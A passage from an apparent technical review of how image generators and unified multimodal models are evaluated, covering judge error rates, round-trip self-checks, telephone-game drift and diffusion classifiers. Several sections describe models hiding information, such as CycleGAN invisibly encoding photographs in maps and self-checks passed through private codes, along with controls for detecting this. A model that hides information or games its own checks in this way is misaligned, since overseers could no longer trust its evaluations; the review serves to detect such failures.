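A judge that ranks well can still give inaccurate scores. On the new benchmark, human raters found that 31.0% of Gemini's images got everything in the prompt right, but Soft-TIFA gave Gemini a score of 44.6%. Part of the excess comes from the formula, which takes the geometric mean of the answers' probabilities. If four answers have a probability of 0.95 and the fifth 0.05, the image is almost certainly wrong, yet the geometric mean is 0.53. Soft-TIFA's score is therefore too high for Gemini if read as the share of correct images, while the old judge's score is too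 low.

*EPIC* (2026), which proposes a way to improve how generators follow complex prompts, also casts doubt on GenEval's judge. GPT-5.5 rechecked 227 of the paper's images that the judge had rejected and accepted 190 (83.7%). However, the check had no human ratings to confirm GPT-5.5's verdicts and covered only rejected images, so it can't show how many wrong images GenEval's judge accepted. *DynEval* (2026) argues more broadly that automated judges often miss failures or score them inconsistently.

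### Remedies and their limits

A second judge helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If each judge accepts 10% of wrong images and their errors are independent, both will accept only 1% of them. Requiring both to accept an image also rejects more correct ones. If each accepts 93% of correct images, both will accept only about 86%. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* reports scores from two vision-language models, which is a sensible precaution, although two models of the same general type may well share some failings.

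It is hard to find classifiers whose errors are independent. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images to fool one ImageNet network, then showed them to another that differed only in its random starting values. The second network gave the same label in 64% of cases. Agreement fell to about 20% between networks with different architectures, still far above the 0.1% expected by chance. Even when they averaged the confidence of three different networks, they could evolve images that scored above 90% for 231 of the 1,000 categories. Judges that work in different ways and learned from different data, such as a detector and a question-answering model, should be fooled by the same images less often.

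An "other" option lets a judge reject an image instead of forcing a label on it. Nguyen and colleagues tried this by adding their fooling images to the training data as an extra class. It didn't help the digit classifier, which newly evolved images still fooled with 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of retraining. For ImageNet, it cut the median confidence in new fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same technique into the extra class, because it had learned to detect the technique rather than whether a picture shows anything. A judge trained to reject one generator's failures could likewise reject that generator's good images.

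Human raters can check a sample without rating everything. If they find that a share a of the accepted images and a share r of the rejected ones are correct, then

s = A a + (1 − A) r

With A = 0.90, a = 0.95 and r = 0.30, s is 0.885. This estimate doesn't rely on error rates from real photographs, and 200 images from each group would be enough to estimate s to within about three percentage points. People are not a perfect standard either. In Kamath and colleagues' study of GenEval, all three raters agreed on 85.1% of images, even with instructions that covered difficult cases. The raters also answered a separate question about image quality, so that they wouldn't mark down a correct image for looking bad.

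The tester can also use these ratings to calibrate the judge, by measuring t and f on images from the generator under test. The correction can then be applied to thousands more images, but only from that generator, with the same settings and similar requests. Retraining a judge on difficult examples doesn't remove this restriction. When Qu and Xie trained CLIP further on photographs with pasted objects, the gap between usual and unusual combinations shrank from ten points to one on new photographs of that kind. On fully generated images, this training made almost no difference compared with the same training on unedited photographs.

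The quality of the generator determines which error rate deserves more effort. In the first example of the correction, where s is 0.97, a ten-point mistake in f changes the result by less than half a point, but a one-point mistake in t changes it by about one point. Raters should therefore spend most of their time measuring how many good images the judge rejects if the generator is strong. The wrong images that the judge accepts matter more if the generator is weak.

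## When one system both makes the image and names it

Suppose a model draws a cat when asked for a "dog" and a dog when asked for a "cat". It also labels pictures of cats "dog" and pictures of dogs "cat". Each label comes back unchanged after the round trip, so the model scores 100% on these two labels when it classifies its own images, but 0% when a competent external classifier does.

Longer lists of labels allow many more codes of this kind. There are 3,628,800 ways to match the ten digit names with the ten digits, including the usual one. A model could draw according to any of them, reverse the match when it reads, and score 100% on a self-check. In 1,334,961 of them, no digit keeps its own name, so the model would score 0% on an external check. The average external score over all 3,628,800 is 10%, the same as guessing. So a perfect self-check score doesn't show which code the model uses.

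The formula for a judge's errors also applies when a model judges its own images. The cat-and-dog model has s = 0, because none of its images show what the label names, and f = 1, because it accepts all of them. An outside judge has a high f only if its weaknesses happen to match the generator's mistakes. In a self-check, the same training may have shaped both the generator and the classifier, so a match would be much less surprising.

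A complete swap is unlikely in a model that learned from captioned photographs, because it learned both to draw and to label from captions that follow ordinary usage. A swap is also easy to detect by showing the model a real photograph of a cat. A faint mark that the model adds to its own images and later uses to label them would be harder to find. An ordinary recognition test could miss the mark because it needn't affect how the model labels real photographs.

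### A photograph hidden in a map

Faint marks of this kind do arise in practice. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, studied CycleGAN, a system that translates between two kinds of images. One of its networks, F, turned aerial photographs into maps, and another, G, turned maps into aerial photographs. They learned from about 1,000 examples of each, without any information about which map belonged to which photograph. Training rewarded outputs that looked real, and it penalised any difference between an image and its round trip:

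cycle loss = ‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

The reconstructed photographs contained details that the maps didn't appear to show, although F was supposed to put the content of the photograph into the visible features of the map. A white roof with a pattern of black dots became a solid grey area on the map, yet G put every dot back in its place. When the researchers amplified the contrast, they found a fine pattern in parts of the map that had looked empty.

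Adding random noise to the map showed that most of the information used for the reconstruction was in faint, fine-grained detail rather than in the streets and buildings. Noise with a standard deviation of only three of the 256 brightness levels, too faint to see, did nearly the maximum damage to the reconstruction. JPEG compression also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which varied gradually across the map, had little effect.

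This detail worked as a systematic code. The researchers edited a tree into a field at two places and recorded how each edit changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced both trees. They could also add a faint signal to virtually any map to make G produce an aerial photograph of their choice. The signal needed became weaker as training went on, so G was becoming more sensitive to it.

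The researchers trace the problem to a mismatch between photographs and maps. Many photographs, with different roof colours and trees, correspond to the same map, but training required the exact photograph to be recovered, so F had to store the missing details in the map. There is less reason for a generator to hide a label, because a picture of a dog can show that it is a dog. But a label is also much easier to hide than a photograph, since ten yes-or-no marks can distinguish 1,024 categories.

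CycleGAN was trained on the same round trip that the researchers examined. The experiment is strong evidence that such training can produce a private code, but much weaker evidence that a model has one if its two halves were never trained together on the round trip.

### Agents that agree about noise

Private codes can also arise when the message is a symbol instead of an image. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt a game for two neural networks, a sender and a receiver. Both get the same two pictures of different things, such as a beaver and a bayonet, as vectors from an existing image classifier. The target is marked for the sender, which sends one of 100 symbols. The receiver gets the pictures in random order and must pick the target, and both networks get a reward if it succeeds. In a harder version, the receiver gets pictures of a different beaver and a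 different bayonet.

The pairs of networks that learned the first game scored about as well on random noise as on pictures. The best pair picked the target 100% of the time with pictures and 95% of the time when the researchers replaced the image vectors with noise. Chance is 50%. A pair trained on the harder version scored 83% on different pictures of the same things and 87% on noise.

Bouchacourt and Baroni also compared which pictures each network treated as similar. In the successful runs of the first game, the sender's similarities correlated at 0.98 with the receiver's, but each correlated at only 0.33 with the similarities between the original image vectors. Two avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the original vectors but −0.27 in the sender, while a cabin in a field and a telephone went from 0.02 to 0.94. The symbols had no stable meaning either. When the researchers swapped the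 target within a pair of noise vectors, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of cases, so the symbol apparently encoded how one input differed from the other.

*The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) suggests that networks can win such games easily by turning low-level image content, perhaps even pixels, into a hash code, which identifies an image without describing what it shows. This can't fully explain the result in the harder version, because 83% is well above chance and the two beaver pictures have different pixels. The networks must have used something that pictures of the same thing tend to share, though it could be as simple as a colour.

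Training rewarded these networks for agreeing, just as it rewards a model that trains on its own round trips. They reached almost perfect agreement without organising the pictures by what the pictures showed. The game is not a round-trip test in the usual sense, because the networks didn't draw anything.

### From paired systems to unified models

A round-trip test is more trustworthy when its two models were trained separately. In *Do DALL-E and Flamingo Understand Each Other?* (2022), Li, Gu and colleagues paired the captioning model BLIP with the image generator Stable Diffusion, because DALL-E and Flamingo weren't publicly available. For each photograph, BLIP generated ten captions and Stable Diffusion generated an image from each. The researchers then chose the caption whose image was most similar to the original photograph.

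The chosen captions were also closer to human ones. On NoCaps, a collection with many unusual objects, they scored 80.3 on CIDEr, a measure of word overlap with human captions, compared with 74.1 for an ordinary sample of BLIP's captions. On the more familiar COCO photographs, the score rose only from 90.1 to 92.0. The method also worked in reverse, for choosing images. Stable Diffusion generated ten images from a caption, BLIP described each one, and the images whose descriptions best matched the caption had better FID than ordinary samples (29.6 against 32.4 on NoCaps).

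BLIP and Stable Diffusion could not have developed a shared code before this experiment, and human captions provided an outside standard. The results support using round trips to choose between several outputs. They are weaker evidence that the two systems "understand each other", in the title's words, because average caption quality can rise slightly while many misunderstandings remain.

Unified multimodal models can both generate images and answer questions about them. For UniCycle, the self-check from *UniCorn*, Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about what each instruction implies, covering more than ten task categories. The model generates an image from each instruction and answers each question about it separately. A separate language model then compares the answers with the instruction and the reference answers. The soft score is the average share of correct answers, much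 as in TIFA, and the hard score counts an instruction only if every answer is correct.

On the 1,401 items, the open unified model BAGEL has a hard score of 36.6%, Show-o2 36.1% and Janus-Pro 9.9%. Yet Janus-Pro scores slightly higher than BAGEL (80 against 78) on GenEval, the external check based on an object detector. Han and colleagues conclude that Janus-Pro has a gap between generating images and understanding the ones it generates.

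Hard scoring exaggerates this gap. If each instruction had five questions and errors were independent, a model that answered 63% of questions correctly would have a hard score of 9.9%, and one that answered 82% correctly would have about 37%. The external language model doesn't solve the problem of private codes, because it compares answers rather than checking what the image shows. If the model draws a cat for "dog" and then answers "dog", the answer passes.

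Some questions may also be easy to answer without the image. A model that tends to answer "yes" will score well if most correct answers are "yes", and a question can reveal what the instruction probably was. UniCycle therefore has no simple chance level like 1/K, but a tester can estimate a baseline by having the model answer the same questions about a blank or unrelated image.

Unified-Bench goes the other way, from image to caption and back. *Unified Multimodal Models as Auto-Encoders* reports these similarity scores, shown here for two of the four networks that compare the images and for the average of all four:

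| Model | CLIP | DINO-v3 | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE (trained on this round trip) | 90.50 | 77.54 | 86.09 |
| GPT-4o-Image | 90.42 | 77.27 | 85.95 |
| BAGEL | 88.97 | 73.05 | 83.48 |
| Janus-Pro | 88.72 | 70.61 | 82.77 |
| UniWorld-V1 | 85.49 | 66.83 | 78.99 |
| Show-o | 80.18 | 51.51 | 69.16 |

Here Janus-Pro is less than a point behind BAGEL, although its hard score on UniCycle is about a quarter of BAGEL's. One likely reason is that similarity scores rise with general resemblance. A kitchen with three chairs instead of four still looks much like the original, but it would fail a hard-scored question about the number of chairs. Even unrelated photographs usually have some similarity, so a score of 69 doesn't mean that 69% of the content was preserved. With 100 images, the gap of 0.14 between UAE and GPT-4o-Image is too small to rank them.

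### Repeated rounds

Running the loop several times makes small losses easier to see. If a concept has a 94% chance of surviving each round, a single round trip looks almost perfect, but after five rounds the concept is lost in more than a quarter of cases. In *Saying the Unsaid*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) played this kind of "telephone game" with GPT-4o as the captioner and DALL-E 3 as the generator. Even when the starting description contained only one concept, it had vanished or turned into something else after five rounds in 26.4% of cases.

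They then tested 400 pairs of concepts, such as a cow and a cola, with three games of five rounds for each pair. A pair's score is the share of the 15 rounds in which both concepts are still present. In 246 pairs (61.5%), at least one concept was lost at some point. Each pair had three chances to fail, so if all pairs were equally likely to lose a concept, a loss in 27% of games would produce this figure.

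Systems from different companies tended to lose the same pairs, and the scores of OpenAI's, StepFun's and Qwen's systems correlated at about 0.5. Shared habits, perhaps from similar training data, explain this better than a private code in any one system. The scoring wouldn't detect such a code, because a language model looks for the concepts only in the descriptions, not in the images.

Mollah, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *The Telephone Game*, measured drift in seven models, including five unified ones and a pairing of the captioner LLaVA with Stable Diffusion. They used 400 image-caption pairs, half from NoCaps and half from DOCCI, which has detailed descriptions. Some chains started from the caption and others from the image. In one example, a model starts from "a suitcase left of a banana" and draws it correctly. By the fifth generation, the suitcase is no longer convincing and there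 are two bananas. The suitcase soon disappears, and the later images contain many bananas.

The simplest of their three measures is the average similarity to the starting point over all generations. They call it mean cumulative drift, although a higher value means less drift. Another measure fits a curve to the similarity y at generation g:

y = α g^(−β) + γ

Here γ is the level at which similarity settles, α is the amount it can lose and β is the speed of the loss. With α = 0.4, β = 1 and γ = 0.5, similarity falls from 0.9 in the first generation to 0.7 in the second and 0.58 in the fifth. Mollah and colleagues chose this curve because most of the loss occurred early. BAGEL kept the meaning over many generations, while VILA-U and Janus drifted quickly despite competitive scores on single-step tests.

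Low similarity to a short starting text can reflect harmless additions as well as lost content. *Learning How To Ask* (2024) describes a chain that starts from "a happy day". The images change gradually from a wedding shoot to a walk in a garden, and all of them fit the original words. The generator has to add details that a short text leaves open, and the next caption then includes them as part of the content. Chains that start from an image are much more stable because the image already specifies most of these details.

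The third measure of Mollah and colleagues avoids this problem. They run GenEval's tests on the images from every generation, with a newer object detector, and average the results. Because the detector looks for the suitcase, a new background doesn't lower the score. The detector also checks each image independently of the model, so the model can't pass by leaving the suitcase out of an image and still mentioning it in the next caption.

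### Which half failed?

Suppose a model draws the right thing 80% of the time and names pictures correctly 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, about 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of labels come back unchanged. (With ten labels, a naming mistake occasionally cancels a drawing mistake, which adds about 0.2 points.) A model that draws correctly 90% of the time and names correctly 80% of the time also scores about 72%, as does one that draws perfectly and names correctly 72% of the time. The score alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the errors come from drawing or naming.

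Drawing and naming errors may also not be independent. The total is 80% if all the naming errors fall on images that are already wrong, and 70% if they all fall on correct images. A model that has never learned what a phalanger looks like will probably fail at both drawing and naming one, so its total may be higher than the product of its two accuracies.

Longer loops make it harder to find the cause of an error. In *A Model-Internal Protocol for Assessing Multimodal Models as Integrated Systems* (2026), a model describes an image, draws a new one from the description alone, and then answers a question about the original by looking at the new one. The test needs no extra annotation, but a wrong answer could come from any of the three steps. *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2026) makes the same objection to tests in which models reason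 using images they have drawn. It addresses the problem by repeating the task with images made outside the model. If performance recovers, the model's own drawings were probably at fault.

Swapping image generators and captioners between models allows a more complete comparison. Chung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Are Any-to-Any Models More Consistent Across Modality Transfers Than Specialists?*, did this with four "any-to-any" models, which both interpret and generate images. They reasoned that a model with one shared internal space should convert between text and images more consistently than two specialists trained separately. They added two specialist generators, Flux and Stable Diffusion XL, and two specialist captioners, LLaVA and Qwen2-VL, then tested every generator with every captioner in both directions.

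The test used 1,000 photographs, half of them private pictures that could not have been in any model's training data. People wrote a detailed caption and ten yes-or-no questions for each. After a round trip, a separate model answers the questions from the final text or image, and the score is the share of correct answers. Random guessing would score about 50%.

The any-to-any models were not consistently better than pairs of specialists. The best pairing from text to image and back was Flux with Qwen2-VL, at 66.93%, while the best any-to-any model working alone was Seed-X, at 61.45%. The researchers write that the measure "conflates" consistency with the skill of each half. VILA-U, for example, generated images well from almost any captioner's text.

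Their full table makes it possible to separate the two roughly. For each generator, one can average its scores over all six captioners, and for each captioner, its scores over all six generators. Seed-X's images average 59.3%, Seed-X's captions average 59.1%, and the overall mean is 58.7%. If only the skill of the halves mattered, Seed-X should score 59.3 + 59.1 − 58.7, or 59.7%, on its own images. It actually scores 61.45%, which leaves a bonus of 1.8 points for the match between its halves. The table gives the scores from text to image to text, in per cent, with this estimate in the last column:

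| Model | Describing its own images | Best other captioner for the same images | Expected from the two halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 55.76 | 55.63 (LLaVA) | 52.9 |
| Emu3 | 60.03 | 62.61 (LLaVA) | 59.6 |
| Seed-X | 61.45 | 60.95 (Qwen2-VL) | 59.7 |
| VILA-U | 58.12 | 57.87 (Qwen2-VL) | 57.0 |

The bonus is positive for all four models, and it is also positive in the other direction. It averages 1.5 points from text to text and 0.7 from image to image. Skill matters far more, since replacing Chameleon with Flux as the generator raises the average over captioners by almost eight points. Chameleon's bonus of 2.9 points is the largest, but its scores are so close to guessing that a weak generator or captioner can't lower them much further. With 10,000 questions, the standard error of each score is at least half a point, so the other bonuses are only suggestive.

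A real bonus might arise because the system's two halves share an accurate representation of what is in the picture, or because they share conventions that other models don't follow.

Chung and colleagues extended the test by editing the material in the middle of the loop. For example, an outside tool changes an image that the model has drawn, and the model then describes the edited version. That description should match the original caption with the same edit made to it. Most of the any-to-any models did fairly well when they handled both halves of the loop, but they often did as well or better when another model handled one half. The researchers see this as a sign of weak consistency that a single round trip doesn't reveal.

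### Models that train on the round trip

A model's round-trip check of itself is much harder to interpret if the model was trained on round trips. Such training is useful because it lets a model learn from images without captions and texts without images. *Leveraging Unpaired Data for Vision-Language Generative Models via Cycle Consistency* (2023) has a model generate the missing caption or image, then trains it to recover the original input, and reports better results for both captioning and image generation. *Ask, Solve, Generate* (2026) trains a model with rewards it generates itself for agreement, using only unlabelled images.

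UAE, which leads the Unified-Bench table, started from UniWorld-V1. During training, the model described a photograph, a generator drew an image from that description, and the reward was the similarity between the CLIP vectors of the two images. UAE's average on Unified-Bench rose from 79.0 to 86.1. Since the benchmark measures almost the same thing as the reward, this gain alone is weak evidence of better understanding.

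Other results suggest that the improvement is at least partly real. The DINO-v3 score, which wasn't used in the reward, rose by 10.7 points, while the CLIP score rose by 5.0, so the model hadn't merely learned to exploit CLIP. Its GenEval score rose from 84 to 89. Scores on general tests of image understanding barely changed, with one up 1.3 points and another down 0.4.

The method still leaves room for a private code, because in training the generator received a vector derived from the language model's internal state at the end of the caption, rather than the caption itself. The language model had seen the photograph, so this vector could contain details that the caption left out. A round trip through this vector therefore doesn't show that the caption contains everything needed to redraw the picture.

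UniCorn's training is even closer to its own test, UniCycle. Han and colleagues had BAGEL write 5,000 prompts, draw eight images for each and score the images. They then trained the model on several tasks, including recovering the prompt from the image it had scored highest. Its hard score on UniCycle rose from 36.6% to 46.5%. On TIIF, an external test of how well images follow instructions, its score rose by 3.7 points for short prompts and 1.1 for long ones.

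The researchers also trained a version of BAGEL on data prepared with a much larger outside model, Qwen3-VL. The results of the two versions, in per cent, were:

| Version | UniCycle (self-check) | TIIF | OneIG | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on its own prompts and scores | 46.5 | 73.8 | 42.6 | 55.0 |
| Trained on data from the outside model | 40.0 | 74.4 | 44.9 | 54.0 |

The last three columns are external tests of image generation. The version that learned from its own judgements is 6.5 points ahead on the self-check but slightly behind on two of the three external tests. Han and colleagues take the self-check as a sign that this training coordinates the model's abilities better. The same pattern would appear if the model had partly learned to interpret images in its own style. Testing both versions with each other's images, as Chung and colleagues did with other models, would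 help decide between these explanations.

### Controls for a self-check

Despite these problems, self-checks have some advantages over external checks. They don't need a classifier trained on labelled examples, so they can cover detailed requests and unusual concepts for which no good classifier exists. They also expose real inconsistencies without an outside judge. If a model is asked to draw four frogs and then counts five in its picture, the drawing, the count or both must be wrong. Failure on a clear question is therefore stronger evidence than success, because a private code can produce a false success but not this kind of contradiction.

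Success becomes more informative if an outside judge or a person labels the same images. Each image then falls into one of four groups:

| | Outside judge recovers the label | Outside judge doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Model recovers the label | Probably a real success | Private code, shared mistake or judge error |
| Model doesn't | Probably a reading mistake | Probably a drawing mistake |

The group in the upper right most needs examination. It must contain at least 27% of the images in Bach and colleagues' test on small photographs, because the model recovered 68.1% of labels and the independent judge recovered 41%. If people examined a sample of these images, the results would show whether the judge is too strict or the model is using information that isn't visible.

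Damaging the images slightly can reveal hidden marks, and Chu and colleagues' results suggest using faint noise or JPEG compression. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) instead splits each image CycleGAN produces into patterns of different fineness and sets the finest to zero. This also removes some genuine detail, so the tester should apply the same treatment to real photographs. If the model's accuracy falls sharply on its own images but hardly at all on photographs, a hidden mark is a likely cause. This test won't detect a code that uses coarse or visible features, such as the swap of cats and dogs.

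When the model classifies the image, it should receive only the finished picture, in a new session, without the prompt or any internal vectors from the generator. Otherwise it may recover the label from those instead of from the picture. A tester can check for this by swapping images between prompts. If the model still gives the original label after receiving another prompt's image, it must be getting that label from something other than the image.

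Editing the image with an outside tool tests whether the model's label depends on the visible content. If the tool turns a dog into a cat and leaves the rest of the image alone, the model's answer should change from "dog" to "cat". A model that relies on a mark in the background would keep answering "dog". Tools that redraw the whole image could erase the mark along with the dog, so the tester should confirm that the background pixels haven't changed.

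## Generating without recognising, and recognising without generating

These controls can show that a model labels its own pictures by their visible content. Inferring understanding from drawing also requires that the model draws a dog using the same ability it uses to recognise dogs in photographs and answer questions about them. The evidence for models is mixed, and much of it depends on whether the same network both drew and recognised the images.

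### The claim that generation can exceed understanding

In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West and colleagues (2023) argue that generative models can produce expert-like work without a matching ability to understand it. Training rewards models directly for reproducing such work, but rewards understanding only where it helps them do so. In people, by contrast, basic understanding nearly always comes before expert-level production.

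They define the claim through a comparison with people. If g is performance at generating and u is performance at understanding on a task t, the hypothesis is

if g(human, t) = g(model, t), then u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

where ε is a reasonably large margin. The comparison is necessary because generating and understanding have no common scale. Telling a dog from a teapot is easier than drawing a dog, but finding the one accurate summary among several subtly wrong ones may be harder than writing a summary. A tester could make either ability look stronger by changing the alternatives.

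West and colleagues test understanding in two ways. In selective evaluation, the model chooses the right output from a set of candidates. In interrogative evaluation, it answers questions about an output.

In the language tests, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both generated answers and chose between given ones. On 10 of 13 datasets, at least one of the models did better than people at generating answers but worse than people at choosing them, and on seven of those datasets both models did. GPT-4 always chose the right summary of a news article when the alternatives were about something else, but its accuracy fell to 19% when the alternatives were subtly wrong, while people remained accurate.

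Style may explain part of that fall. People wrote the correct summaries, while GPT-4 wrote the hard alternatives from altered articles. Human raters often preferred GPT-4's writing to human writing, so GPT-4 may also have chosen its own summaries for their style, even when they were less accurate.

Understanding doesn't always lag behind generation, even in the same model. When GPT-4 had to write under exact constraints, such as a ten-word sentence with particular words in the third, seventh and last positions, it was often better at judging whether its text met the constraints than at meeting them.

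### Why the image results don't show a split within one model

In the image half of the study, Midjourney generated the images and other networks interpreted them. CLIP and its open version, OpenCLIP, chose which of two images matched a prompt, while BLIP-2, Bard and BingChat answered questions about the images. West and colleagues used separate systems because the strongest image generators were usually not the strongest interpreters at the time. But when one network misinterprets an image, that doesn't show that the network that generated it lacks understanding. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025) also object, in *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*, that using separate models makes it hard to assess how the two abilities are related.

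OpenCLIP chose the correct image almost 100% of the time when the wrong image came from a different prompt. Its accuracy fell to about 69%, compared with 50% for guessing, when the wrong image was a failed attempt at the same prompt. People scored between 86% and 100% on these harder pairs, depending on the source of the prompts.

Those hard alternatives were Midjourney's own mistakes. Midjourney succeeded on 63% to 85% of prompts, depending on their source, but it drew four images per prompt and was scored on the best one. Even at 85%, as few as 21% of the individual images might have been right, if each successful prompt had only one good image. People did the recognition needed to pick out that image.

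West and colleagues also didn't measure how well people draw. They assumed, surely correctly, that an average person couldn't match Midjourney's style, but they scored generation by whether the image matched the prompt. A rough sketch of three circles to the left of a square can match its description perfectly. Midjourney succeeded on 80% of the prompts about objects, counts and positions, and people with a pencil might well do better. So the image results don't show that Midjourney is better than people at producing images that match a prompt, which is what matters for a concept test.

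The gap in answering questions was smaller. The largest BLIP-2 model was 5 to 11 points less accurate than people. All of these systems date from 2023 or earlier, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones.

### Using a generator as a classifier

A diffusion model learns to predict the noise in a noisy image, usually with the help of a caption. Two studies from 2023 turned this skill into a way of recognising images without any further training: Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues, in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, and Clark and Jaini, in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*. To decide whether a photograph shows a dog or a cat, the tester

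1. adds a known pattern of random noise to the photograph;
2. has the model predict the noise, once with a caption for "dog" and once with a caption for "cat";
3. measures how far each prediction is from the noise actually added;
4. repeats this with many patterns and amounts of noise, and chooses the label with the lower average error.

In symbols, the chosen label is

ŷ = the label c that minimises the average, over t and ε, of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c)‖²

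where ε is the added noise, x_t is the photograph with noise at level t, and ε_θ is the model's prediction. A low error means that the photograph is a likely image for that label, so the average error can stand in for p(x | y) in Bayes' rule, which also underlies Classification Accuracy Score.

The error varies far more between noise patterns than between labels. Both studies therefore use the same patterns for every label and compare the differences in error between labels. The method is still slow. Li and colleagues needed about 1,000 seconds to classify one photograph among ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

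With this method, Stable Diffusion 2.0 classified 61.4% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 58.2% for an older CLIP model and 76.8% for a large OpenCLIP model. Li and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier on pictures that Stable Diffusion had generated from category names, and it classified only 18.9% correctly. The generator's noise predictions thus showed much more of what it had learned than its finished pictures did.

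A second generator, DiT, was trained only on ImageNet, which allows a fairer comparison. Although it had learned only to generate images, it classified 79.1% of the photographs correctly, compared with 76.7% for ResNet-50 and 81.2% for the best ordinary classifier tested.

Li and colleagues then used Winoground, where two captions contain the same words in a different order, such as "a mug in some grass" and "some grass in a mug". The model has to match both captions to the right images. Stable Diffusion succeeded in 38.5% of cases and OpenCLIP in 33.0%. Chance is 25%, and people score 89.5%. Stable Diffusion takes its text encoder from OpenCLIP, so its advantage probably comes from how it connects the words to the image.

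Clark and Jaini tested Imagen on Geirhos and colleagues' pictures with conflicting shapes and textures. Imagen identified the shape 84.4% of the time, compared with 51.6% for CLIP. Clark and Jaini also suggest that a generator's strengths carry over to recognition. Imagen, which draws text well, identified 62.7% of digits in photographs of house numbers, while Stable Diffusion, which draws text badly, identified 13.4%. However, those photographs are tiny, and Stable Diffusion had trained only on large images. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 61.9% to 34.6% when Clark and Jaini shrank the photographs to 64 by 64 pixels, so image size could explain much of the difference.

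Imagen's recognition also had gaps. When two captions described both objects in a scene by shape and size, it chose the right one 99% of the time. When the captions described only one of the objects, its accuracy was 48% to 51%, no better than guessing. In a similar test with colours, it often chose a caption with the colour of the larger object, even if the caption gave that colour to the wrong shape. Clark and Jaini suspect that knowing the colour of a large area helps the model remove noise. If so, the generator recognises the features that help it generate images, which aren't always the ones being tested.

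These results are good evidence that a generator's network holds enough information to tell many categories apart, but weaker evidence that it can recognise things independently, because the tester supplies the list of labels and compares the errors. The method also runs the generating process in reverse, which guarantees some agreement between drawing and recognising.

Jeong and colleagues checked how far that agreement extends. Three versions of Stable Diffusion drew images for GenEval's prompts, three people removed the failures, and each version then matched images to prompts by the noise method. On a version's own images, accuracy at drawing and at recognising had a correlation of 0.77. The models did worse on the full set, which included the failures, so they weren't simply recovering the original prompt from a hidden mark. Some of the scores rest on very few images. For prompts about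 position, for example, the oldest version drew only six acceptable pictures out of 400.

The agreement was much weaker on other images. Stable Diffusion 3 medium, the best of the three at generating images, lost 33 to 40 percentage points on several tasks when the images came from the other two versions. Across ten existing benchmarks, it averaged 39%, compared with 43% for the earlier versions.

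The model's low scores didn't always mean it lacked the information. Jeong and colleagues used a small set of labelled examples to learn which noise levels should count most. On one test of matching attributes to objects, this raised accuracy from 63% to 98%. A recognition test can therefore underestimate a model, just as the drawing test underestimated Bach and colleagues' digit model.

### Words and pictures from the same unified model

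The noise method uses the same network for generating and recognising images, but many unified models have partly separate pathways. According to *What Generation Knows* (2026), early unified models often used one visual representation for both tasks. Later designs increasingly use one encoder for interpreting images, where general meaning matters most, and another for generating them, where detail matters more. A single model can therefore have both abilities even if they share little of its network.

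*Unison* compares recognition and generation by asking the same question about two pictures. The model answers it about a picture supplied with the test. It also draws a picture from the caption, and a separate judge answers the question about that drawing. The consistency score counts only questions where both answers are right. BAGEL scored 96.0% for interpreting, 82.5% for drawing and 80.3% for consistency.

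If BAGEL's errors in interpreting and drawing were unrelated, both answers would be right in 0.96 × 0.825, or 79.2%, of pairs. For each of the 15 models tested, the consistency score is within about two points of the product of the model's two separate scores, so it adds very little to them. For BAGEL it couldn't have added much, because the two scores restrict it to between 78.5% and 82.5%.

The model D-DiT is more consistent than TokenFlow (58.1% against 44.5%), and *Unison* suggests that its more unified design may explain why. But D-DiT also draws correctly more often (65.0% against 47.1%). The products are 56.2% and 43.8%, so accuracy alone accounts for nearly the whole difference.

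A more informative test uses questions that a model can answer either in words or with a picture. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 646 of these for *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*. One version of a question might ask who a person is, and the other might ask for a picture of him. The table shows results, in per cent, for questions about world knowledge. The last two columns are calculated from the first three.

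| Model | Right in words | Right as a picture | Right in both | Right in words when the picture is right | Right in words when the picture is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 88.2 | 58.5 | 52.2 | 89 | 87 |
| Show-o2 | 86.3 | 55.8 | 49.3 | 88 | 84 |
| OmniGen2 | 86.2 | 35.5 | 29.9 | 84 | 87 |
| UniPic2 | 79.6 | 41.2 | 39.3 | 95 | 69 |
| Emu3.5 | 60.1 | 58.3 | 47.7 | 82 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 94.6 | 62.6 | 59.2 | 95 | 95 |

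A correct picture barely helps predict whether BAGEL, OmniGen2 or Gemini can answer the same question in words, though it helps a good deal for Emu3.5. Even for Emu3.5, the link doesn't prove that the model uses one ability for both tasks, because some questions may be easier than others in either form. There are also too few questions for differences of a few points to be meaningful.

Whether a model answers better in words or in pictures depends on the kind of question. On questions about following instructions to change an image, BAGEL was right 59% of the time in words and 76% in pictures, while OmniGen2 was right 10% of the time in words and 56% in pictures.

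Wang and colleagues also combine the results into a gap score from 0 to 100, which is harder to interpret. Emu3.5 has a gap of 93 on questions about numbers, even though it answered only 3% correctly in words and none in pictures. Their results contain at least one error, since they list UniPic2 as answering 7.9% of reasoning questions correctly in both words and pictures but only 3.9% correctly in pictures.

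Their fine-tuning experiments test the link more directly. They taught models a new fact, or changed an old one, through text alone or images alone, then tested the models on both. The change often had little effect on the one not used in training, and outdated knowledge tended to persist. If both abilities drew on one store of knowledge, a change to that store should affect both. But fine-tuning may have taught the models a new response without changing the store.

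*GIR-Bench* (2025) proposes that such gaps occur because models often fail to use knowledge they have when they generate images. The reasoning happens mainly in the language model, and in BAGEL and similar systems only a lightweight connection links the language model to the image generator. If this is right, a bad picture may reflect a problem with the connection rather than missing knowledge.

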